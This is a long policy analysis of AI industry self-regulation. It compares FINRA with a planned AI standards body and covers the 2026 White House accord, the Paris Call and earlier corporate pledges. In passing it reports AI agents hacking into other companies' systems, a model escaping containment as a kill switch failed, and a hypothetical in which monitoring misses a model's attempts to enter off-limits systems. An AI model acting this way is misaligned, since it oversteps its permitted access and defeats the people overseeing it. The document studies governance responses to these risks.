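Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion. Its board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry, so the industry can't outvote the public members. The SEC also sets conditions for who may serve.

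A broker who dislikes a FINRA rule can complain, vote for different governors or sue, but cannot leave FINRA and keep trading. Federal law imposes this restriction, which the industry could not have created by agreement.

### Scandals, Madoff and the Alpine case

Even with these arrangements, FINRA and its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), have missed serious misconduct. In 1994 two economists showed that dealers on the Nasdaq market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The NASD ran the market and was supposed to police it, but outsiders found the pattern in public price data. The SEC responded by requiring self-regulators to have more varied governing boards, including seats for the public.

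Bernie Madoff's fraud was much larger. His firm belonged to FINRA, and for many years it paid old clients with new clients' money while reporting profits that did not exist. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, and FINRA later created an office for whistleblowers. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, had also failed to stop Madoff despite repeated warnings, so the case counts against the SEC as much as against FINRA. Thomas suggests that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers and that a handful of AI developers would be easier to watch. The number of firms surely matters, but Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, and his standing in the industry probably helped him. An AI standards body would examine some of the best-known companies in the world, which also pay the experts in its field.

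The opposite worry is that FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. Congress generally cannot give government power to a private body unless public officials keep control of how the body uses it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 2024 that FINRA's fast procedure for expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case was probably unlawful. The court reasoned that expulsion can close a firm before any official has looked at the merits. The preliminary ruling left the rest of FINRA's system in place. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

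Thomas lists other criticisms of FINRA without fully resolving them. FINRA is not very transparent, and it can spend the fines it collects, which may give it a reason to collect more. People it investigates also lack the protection against self-incrimination that they would have in a government investigation. The SEC has reviewed the model several times and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. However, the SEC has a stake in that conclusion, because without FINRA it would have to inspect thousands of brokers itself.

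### The two bodies side by side

| Feature | FINRA | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | An agreement among companies |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |
| Members | More than 3,000 brokerage firms | Three founders, with others undecided |
| Joining | Compulsory for brokers | No law would require it |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them; the SEC can reject or change them | The body would set them, with no official approval |
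| Inspection | Examiners can investigate members | Support for outside testing, and perhaps its own tests |
| Penalties | Fines, repayment, suspension, permanent bar | Not set out |
| Appeals | Within FINRA, then the SEC, then a court | Not set out |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from industry | Not announced |
| Funding | Industry fees | Not announced, though Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |

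Some of the blanks may be there because the founders haven't finished. They could fill in the board, the funding and the appeals process in a few months, but only a government can supply the legal basis, the supervisor or compulsory membership.

The work would also differ from FINRA's in ways that legislation would not change. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that no FINRA examination has ever produced a finding that was itself a national security asset. If testers discovered that a model could design a new pathogen, their report would be useful to anyone who wanted to make one. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want the body to set up tiers of disclosure before its first dangerous finding. The public would see ratings, developers would see confidential findings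 about their own models, and the government would classify the details of the most dangerous abilities.

Measurement is also harder than it is for FINRA, whose examiners can compare a broker's records with a written rule. An AI tester may get a different result after changing the prompt, and the developer may update the model a week later. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body certify a developer's testing process and continuing monitoring, instead of declaring one version of a model safe. This is sensible, but it makes the certificate less informative, because a company can follow a good process and still build a dangerous model.

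### If a member ignores the body's advice

Suppose one of the founding companies has a model that exceeds the Standards Authority's threshold for help with biological weapons. The body advises the company to withhold the model until it has better safeguards. A competitor is about to launch, and the company releases the model anyway.

The closest case for a broker might be a firm that plans to sell a risky investment to retired customers. FINRA's examiners tell the firm that its checks on who can afford the losses break FINRA's rules. If the firm goes ahead anyway, FINRA can investigate without its consent. If FINRA proves the violation, it can fine the firm, order it to repay the customers, and suspend it. In a very serious case, it can bar the firm, which must then stop trading. The firm can appeal, and after *Alpine*, FINRA can't use a fast procedure to expel it before the SEC reviews the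 case.

However, FINRA could punish the firm only for breaking a rule, not just for disregarding an examiner's opinion. If the Standards Authority only gives advice, a member that ignores it has broken no rule, and even a body with FINRA's powers could not punish it. The founders would first have to write a rule that a member may not release a model above the threshold without approval.

If they did write such a rule, the body could ask the company for an explanation, publish its objections, and expel the company if the membership terms allowed it. If the members had signed a contract that set damages for a breach, the body could also sue to collect them. No report mentions such a contract, but it is probably the strongest tool the founders could create without legislation. The company could still pay the damages, or resign before the next release, and keep selling the model.

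In Thomas's supervised version, the developer would have to submit the results of further safety tests once its model crossed a biological-risk threshold. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to improve the safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model without finishing the process, the SRO could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the SRO failed to act, the supervising agency could go to court to suspend the model.

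Even those penalties would come after the release. A broker can often repay a customer, but no one can repay the victims of an engineered epidemic, so besides penalties like FINRA's, an AI body would also need the power to act before release. That power is more intrusive than those FINRA usually exercises over products, and it makes the constitutional problem in *Alpine* more serious.

### Who would control the body

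Regulatory capture happens when firms start to steer their own regulator. The Standards Authority would be very exposed to this because its founders are choosing its leaders and functions, and may also end up providing most of its funding. Three AI companies could settle a difficult rule in one meeting, which would be harder for FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms because their interests conflict.

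Thomas responds mainly with proposals for the board. Independent governors should outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. Developers would elect the industry governors together, making it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurt a rival. In April Thomas had proposed a seat for every member, but the July article keeps that only as a transitional arrangement, partly because the board would become too large. Thomas also argues that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with public comments would at least make some of that influence public.

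Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a good board is enough. They compare a body funded by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the banks' securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. Many highly rated securities turned out to be nearly worthless. Nguyen and colleagues also note a worry that the interests of FINRA's public governors can shift over time until the board pays less attention to the public.

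The proposed remedy is to separate the funding. AI companies would pay nothing toward the specifications that define what counts as safe. They could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would conduct the evaluations. One suggestion is to pair an organisation like RAND, which has long done classified research, with one like the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights. Each company would also sign a multi-year agreement tying its funding to access to its models, including those used only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

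The companies could adopt much of this immediately, since they can sign a five-year contract without a new statute. The proposal is weakest on the specifications, because Nguyen and colleagues do not name anyone who would pay for them. The article was published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no institutional position on policy, so the proposal represents the views of its three authors.

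Others reject self-regulation more broadly. Bill Gates said in September that it was not enough for AI, and Stan also lists the former Meta executive Nick Clegg among its critics. According to Li, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating another organisation. The critics are right that the founders should not be the final judges of their own conduct. But a private body could improve the tests and qualify good auditors, and a later regulator could use both. The danger is that legislators treat the body as a complete solution and take no further action.

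### Small developers and open models

Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel, quoted in The Straits Times, was also about "who gets to participate." Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models in particular will struggle to help write the standards, Li reports. A small company could then face a test designed around how Google or OpenAI works, with a large compliance department and a model that stays on its developer's servers.

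Thomas replies that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance would not keep many competitors out. This is persuasive for companies that train such models from scratch, but less so for a company that adapts an open model and may have very little money. Hoefer would limit any federal SRO to developers of frontier models and exempt ordinary users of AI, startups that build on another company's model, and researchers. Hoefer adds that the SRO's members should not set the threshold for inclusion, because incumbents could set it low enough to burden a rising competitor or high enough to exempt themselves.

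Thomas's July design would disadvantage companies that deploy open models, since they would answer to the supervising agency but have no part in running the SRO. The agency could keep a register of approved models, tested at public expense, and a company using one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards. Public funding for the tests answers the objection about cost, but not Gomez's objection about who writes the rules.

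Under the same design, a charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the SRO. These suppliers would pass the cost on to all their customers, including small ones, so the large developers would have less influence over its budget. The tradeoff seems fair if the charge stays low, and Thomas would cap it by law as a share of spending on computing.

### Antitrust

FINRA can hold thousands of competing firms to common standards because Congress wrote the arrangement into law. The Standards Authority would have no such protection, and its legal risk would depend on what it did. If it published a common test for biological risk, it would be doing what many industry standards bodies do, and courts often accept that. A rule that no member may release a model without approval would be riskier, for the same reason as a joint pause. If members also persuaded customers to avoid a company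 they had expelled, this might look like a boycott.

The sanctions most likely to change a company's behaviour are also the most likely to bring a lawsuit. The founders could lower that risk by choosing milder sanctions, but these would do little to restrain the body's members.

Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers that would be exempt from antitrust liability. The new body could then submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that did not follow them. This would give developers a commercial reason to comply even without a new statute. But this route depends on the president's interest, and the draft executive order stalled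 because it lacked support within the administration.

Hanley and Rao's objection to an exemption still applies to what each company does alone, but it does not cover joint discipline, because when members agree to punish another member, they are acting together.

### Companies that stay outside

According to Li, the working group does not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Thomas notes that xAI was the only major American developer that had not joined the Frontier Model Forum by April. Chinese developers have no evident reason to submit to a body founded by their American competitors. If these developers stayed out, the founders would bear the cost of testing alone, and the public would get only part of the protection.

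Supporters of a voluntary start can point to the brokers, who managed for decades without compulsory membership. Hoefer thinks AI is still at that early stage, and that a voluntary period would let the testers learn before Congress made anything compulsory. But the discounts under the Maloney Act made it expensive for brokers to stay outside, and the SEC already had legal authority over the market. The AI companies could try a similar incentive, such as giving members cheaper access to one another's models, but without a law behind it, that would invite the antitrust suit they fear.

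Compulsory membership would deal with American holdouts but not fully with foreign ones. Thomas would not let foreign companies vote on American rules or take part in sensitive tests. The law would bar cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version they sold. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still obtain an uncertified model, but the rule would reach businesses, which account for most use. In the longer term, Google proposes that each country test its own developers' models and recognise other countries' approvals. That would require considerable trust between the United States and China.

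### How much government to add

Thomas's argument for a supervised SRO starts from the prisoner's dilemma developers face, in which promises made by individual companies tend to fail. Compulsory rules put every developer in the same position. An industry body can also hire people the government can't afford (Thomas puts a good AI engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year) and can update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. The supervisor would make sure that it does so, and could write a rule itself if the SRO failed to produce an adequate one by a deadline.

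Frazier thinks this arrangement would be unstable. If the government supervises loosely, a private body may decide which companies can do business, with too little accountability. If it supervises closely enough to satisfy the courts, the body takes on the approvals, appeals and delays it was meant to avoid. Frazier would split the work among several smaller bodies. One for hacking risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. Private experts would write standards and run tests, but any order to block a release would come from a federal agency or take effect only after an agency promptly reviews it.

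Frazier is right that writing a test and blocking a product need different safeguards, but Congress could also set different safeguards for each within a single body. Separate bodies are less attractive when one model can write software, answer medical questions and search for weaknesses in a bank's network, because its developer might need clearance from several of them. Frazier also does not say which agency would supervise tests for loss of control over AI, a risk that no existing agency regulates.

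A third view stems from distrust of the likely supervisor. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, calls for independent standards and audits but opposes a regulator controlled by the White House. Thomas accepts part of the premise. Because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, Thomas relies on the SRO's own board for independence. Its members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could still veto new members, so this protection would be incomplete.

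The administration has not given the Standards Authority any supervisor. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the task force President Trump set up in October has no statutory authority. Its approval therefore could not make an industry standard binding. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, another Cato article, welcomed the voluntary commitments released by the White House and leading AI companies as a path toward self-regulation, though questions remained unanswered.

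## The September 2026 White House accord and the November Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, five days after The Information reported that the planned standards body would go ahead without the government, President Trump hosted a lunch for technology executives, and six companies signed one page of safety commitments. Trump posted it online as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence." Hiscott and Hendrycks explain that "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. News reports mostly use the document's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities."

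Sundar Pichai signed for Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. President Trump also signed. Of the three executives whose proposals had opened the debate that summer, only Amodei signed in person. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign, and neither did the chipmaker AMD, though its chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the lunch.

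The administration had reasons to want an agreement that week. According to *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the administration was under growing scrutiny after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Local opposition to data centres was also a problem for Republicans five weeks before the midterm elections. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summary is fair at least on speed. Amodei had called for slower development 17 days earlier, but none of the accord's four points would slow it.

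### Four layers of control

The accord rests on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." Its four points resemble the way US public companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, staff who check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of directors who hear from both the staff and the auditor. Securities law defines these accounting roles in detail, but the accord doesn't define its own versions. Under securities law, an auditor can't sell many kinds of consulting to a company whose books it audits, directors on the audit committee can't take other fees from the company, and investors can read the auditor's opinion every year.

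Under the first point, each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and how well they are aligned. The controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." They apply during training as well as deployment, which is a strength because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. But nobody has defined "robust," and whether an action is "unintended" depends only on what the company intended. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* adds that the companies agreed to resolve any issues promptly. They did not agree to hold a model back until then, which is much the same gap that Ee and O'Brien found in the 2023 text.

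Each company is also to empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended." An outsider could find out whether such a team exists, but its value depends on whether it can stop a training run or a launch when managers object, and the signers did not say that it could. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a New York Times story from the day of the signing. The newspaper reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company had ignored them. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who could see the problem but could not make the company fix it.

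The outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the company's control and monitoring systems work as intended. The assessment need not include any test of the model itself, and a company with weak controls could pass if they run as designed. TechSpot notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. The accord has no safeguard like the random assignment of evaluators that Anthropic suggested in June. It also leaves open whether an evaluator counts as independent if it earns most of its income from the company it examines or employs the company's former staff.

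The board committee is the easiest of the four to check, because a company can publish the members' names. The committee is supposed to be independent, oversee the internal and external auditors and the teams that run the controls, and receive reports from them. But independent directors have limited power at a company with a controlling shareholder. Zuckerberg, for example, holds a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who oppose him. No one has to pass the committee's reports on to a government, the other signers or the public.

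Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring missed a third of a new model's attempts to get into off-limits systems. The auditor tells the committee, whose directors ask for improvements but accept management's view that engineers can make them after the launch. The model goes on sale that week. The company's team, auditor and committee have each done what the accord requires. Critics could argue that the company broke the first point because its controls were plainly not robust, but they would not know about the auditor's finding.

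### What "morally binding" could mean

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution." Duball reports that no enforcement mechanism was announced, and TechSpot found no mention of repercussions for a company that fell short. It is also unclear how firmly the companies committed. Reuters describes the four steps in the document as requests, while TechSpot writes that the companies agreed to the internal controls and were "asked" to bring in auditors. Critics will find it harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise if the president only asked it to act.

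A moral obligation can still have force if other people can see when a company breaks it. The executives stood behind Trump on the White House driveway for about half an hour while he took questions, and a signer that then ignored the accord would embarrass both itself and him. Trump could also retaliate in ways that the accord doesn't mention. Anthropic had taken two models offline in June at the Commerce Department's demand, and federal agencies buy a great deal of software. But the president decides whether to retaliate, and he might overlook a breach by a company he favours that he would punish severely in a rival.

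Ordinary law might help a little. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could treat it as deception if a company advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC, as Duball points out. Someone harmed by a model might also cite the accord in court as evidence of what a careful developer does. AI companies already take lawsuits seriously. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

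All of these pressures depend on someone outside the company finding out about the breach. The accord's most serious weakness is therefore that it doesn't require findings to be published. This is probably more serious than the lack of a penalty, because embarrassment can work without a fine, but only if people outside the boardroom learn of the findings.

### Whether a law should follow

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and "isn't the only thing we will ever do." He said its purpose was to assure the American public that the technology was trustworthy. Announcing an audit can reassure the public, but a company can show that it deserves the public's trust only if it lets people see the findings.

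Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" and that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." His reason was that companies can build safety technology alongside new capabilities. That is true, but testing for longer than a rival still has a commercial cost. Amodei was more guarded, saying that AI had "very real risks" and that the means of addressing them were still under discussion. But he also spoke of winning the AI race and winning it safely, which was much milder language than he had used in his essay.

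Duball describes the accord as a stopgap in place of a federal law, which Trump continued to oppose, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering turning the framework into binding regulation. Both reports may be accurate, because a president can oppose a new statute and still want to give an agreement some force through executive orders or federal contracts. Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex, although the document he had just signed relies on outside assessors.

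House Speaker Mike Johnson said that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive." The lack of consensus is the more convincing obstacle to making the accord law. Technical progress is a reasonable objection to a law that lists particular tests or amounts of computing power, but a duty to hire an independent auditor and publish the results would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

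Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejected the voluntary approach. Pascal told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms was "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that drive unsafe decisions and harm the public. "Only" is probably too strong, because a good auditor could catch a dangerous fault even under a voluntary scheme. But Pascal is right about the incentives, because the accord adds to each signer's costs and doesn't stop competitors from skipping the same work. Londono, who wants self-regulation to succeed, saw the document as a path toward a standard, which implies that it was not yet one.

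### What followed by early December

Trump said at the signing that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he named no members. One defect of the original page was that it set no deadlines. His task force and the six companies fixed this in early December by agreeing on some.

The government has made more visible progress than the companies. As of early December 2026, no signer had published an auditor's report under the accord or publicly said that it had formed a board committee to comply with it. The companies may have done more in private, as the accord allows. Two months is also a short time to choose an auditor and complete a serious review.

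Anthropic and OpenAI will be poor test cases of the accord's effect, even if they publish something soon. Amodei had promised before the accord to admit outside evaluators, and Altman had said OpenAI would do the same, so their evaluators' work would be weak evidence of what the accord changed. A first outside audit at a signer that had not already offered such access would be much better evidence.

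### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 people, many of whom joined by video. Governments and companies signed the resulting declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" the participants, although not all of them had signed.

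The list of signatories is slightly uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Canada described the declaration as open to new endorsements, which would explain the extra governments but not the missing company. The preambles also differ, though not in a way that affects anyone's duties. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, and the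 Canadian version does not.

The Paris Call is much longer than the White House accord and in places goes further. The signers agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and results. They also want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering loss of control as well as help with cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. This is a sensible way to help outsiders check a company, because employees often learn of problems first. But most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, whose government made no such commitment in Paris.

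The promise about outside testing is far weaker. Developers commit unconditionally to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk," and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements." The first condition lets a company decide that a particular model doesn't need an outside evaluation. The last condition, consistency with existing practices, is worse because a company can meet it without changing anything.

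Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is one of the declaration's most concrete commitments, and a developer could show an evaluator that its switch works. The need for it is clear, since TechSpot had reported that a model at OpenAI escaped containment and that the company's kill switch failed. But the declaration doesn't specify when a developer must use the switch, and the words "within their control" exclude copies of an open model that other people are running. For open models, developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards.

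Another passage is stronger than anything in the White House accord. The signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. The European Union's AI Act already supplies some binding rules in France, Finland and the Netherlands. But the commitment requires nothing where an authority has set no standard, and the United States still has no general federal standard for frontier models.

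The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. It also has no deadlines. A shared limit would specify, for example, how much help with a biological weapon a model could give before no developer may release it. Without one, two companies could find the same danger, reach opposite decisions about releasing their models, and both still comply with the declaration. The signers committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they did not say how quickly anyone must report. They left open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. As of early December, they had not announced that the public repository was open, and they had set no date for opening it.

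### Two lists with two names in common

| Company | Main business | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Frontier models, search and cloud computing | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Social networks and AI models | Signed | Did not sign |
| xAI | AI models | Signed | Did not sign |
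| Nvidia | AI chips | Signed | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mistral AI | French AI models, many of them open | Did not sign | Signed |
| Cohere | Canadian AI models for businesses | Did not sign | Signed |
| Hugging Face | Platform for sharing models | Did not sign | Signed |
| Black Forest Labs | German image models | Did not sign | Signed |
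| Domyn | Italian AI models | Did not sign | Signed |
| Synthesia | British AI video | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sakana AI | Japanese AI research | Did not sign | On Canada's list only |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Several of the other companies in Paris do not build frontier models, so promises about such models required little of them. Cohere's signature is more interesting because it came two months after the company's head, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel. Cohere signed alongside two of those companies, in a process that governments had convened and that remained open to others. This suggests that smaller developers may accept common standards more readily when their largest competitors are not the hosts.

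Google's absence is harder to reconcile with what its executives had said. Hassabis wanted an American body's tests to develop into shared international standards, and the evaluation framework promised in Paris was an attempt to start work on such standards.

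## Ethics principles and early pledges, 2016 to 2022

In September 2016, Google announced the Partnership on AI with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, a non-profit that academics and campaign groups soon joined. Members agreed to a short list of tenets that committed them to spread the benefits of AI widely, protect privacy, and oppose uses of the technology that violated human rights or international conventions. The partnership had no inspectors or penalties, and members could ignore the guidance it published. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020 because it had not seen the partnership change the member companies' attitudes. That was one member's opinion, but the tenets were so general that the companies could not easily have disproved it.

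In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought researchers and executives to Asilomar in California. They produced 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of attendees supported. Hassabis and Musk both endorsed the list. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another is that AI systems that can improve themselves should be under strict control, which is close to what Amodei asked Congress for in November 2026. The 90% rule helps explain why the principles were both widely supported and vague, since competitors can easily agree to avoid a race if none of them has to slow down.

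### Google's promise on weapons and surveillance

Google's best-known promise was more specific, and its own staff forced the company to make it. Google had developed AI that analysed drone footage for Project Maven, a US military programme. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and that dozens resigned in May. Google then said it would let the contract lapse, and on 7 June Pichai published a set of AI principles.

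Seven of Google's AI principles were aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. Pichai also listed what Google would not do, as City AM's *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles* reports. The company ruled out anything likely to cause overall harm, as well as weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help someone else to do so. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and any purpose contrary to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, according to Digital Trends.

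The ban on weapons would clearly have stopped Google from building a guided missile, but it might not have stopped Project Maven. Software that picks out vehicles in drone footage injures nobody, but an officer might use the results to choose a target, and Google would have had to decide whether that counted as "directly" facilitating injury. The surveillance promise was even looser, because governments disagree sharply about what surveillance is acceptable. *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018), an AFP story, reports that Google also kept the right to do other military work, including cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

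The promise did appear to affect Google's business decisions. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive. By December 2022 Google was one of four companies sharing the replacement contract, although its promise had not changed.

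On 4 February 2025 Google removed its entire list of "AI applications we will not pursue" (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). In its place Google promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to align its work with users' goals, social responsibility, international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Google's procedures would still take human rights law into account, but the principles no longer used it to identify projects the company would refuse.

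Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, gave the reasons in a blog post. They wrote that the technology had evolved since 2018, according to TRT World's *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025). They also pointed to a "global competition" for AI leadership, as Fortune (2025) reports, and argued that democracies should lead. When AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred AFP to the post, which did not mention the promises, according to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

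The first reason is weak because the 2018 list mostly excluded purposes, such as injuring people, and better technology doesn't make those exclusions obsolete. The argument about democracies is more serious. Someone who believes that democratic countries need AI weapons to deter their rivals could reasonably conclude that the 2018 promise was a mistake. But it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its limit on surveillance, which one might have expected a company guided by "freedom, equality, and respect for human rights" to keep.

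*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise. Google could answer that Pichai had said in 2018 that the company would adapt its approach as it learned. It had never promised to keep the list permanently or to consult anyone before changing it. The staff who had won the promise were also in a weaker position by then. Google had fired dozens of employees in April 2024 after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The old list might have allowed that work too, but Google no longer had to check the work against it.

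A narrower pledge on weapons, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2018, remains in place. Its signers promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without a human decision. More than 160 companies and organisations signed, including DeepMind, as did some 2,400 individuals, including Hassabis and Musk. Google's reversal does not contradict this pledge, because a company can build a great deal of military AI that leaves a person to give the order to fire. The signers did not settle how much that person must do, so the pledge may allow an officer to approve a target every few seconds from a computer's list. It's also unclear whether the pledge covers all of Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with another of its laboratories.

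### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its Charter, which Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory without a commercial product. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety, and its withdrawal would remove a reason for the leader to rush. Most other pledges of the period committed companies to avoiding some harm, not to giving up competition.

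OpenAI planned to settle the details in "case-by-case agreements," but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. For the promise to apply, someone would have to decide that the rival shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously, was probably within two years of AGI, and would get there before OpenAI. The Charter doesn't specify who would decide. Presumably OpenAI's own leaders would, and they now have a strong commercial reason to find that a rival fails at least one of these conditions.

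The last condition gives them the easiest way out. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by campaigners who opposed OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, points out that in August 2026 Altman said he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. A company that expects to build AGI first can always deny that a rival has met the condition.

OpenAI's promise to assist a rival never had a panel to judge AGI, but the company took more care over who would judge it when money was involved. Willison traces a separate clause under which Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, would lose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would check any declaration of AGI. The clause apparently ended in April 2026.

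Microsoft may also have been able to block part of the promise. Tech Brew, summarising an investigation by *The New Yorker*, describes notes that Amodei took while working at OpenAI. He had pushed for the clause and made it his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger under it. Amodei now runs a competitor, so he is not a neutral witness. Even if the notes are accurate, OpenAI could still have stopped competing or lent its researchers to the other project, though an agreement to stop competing would raise the same antitrust problem as a joint pause.

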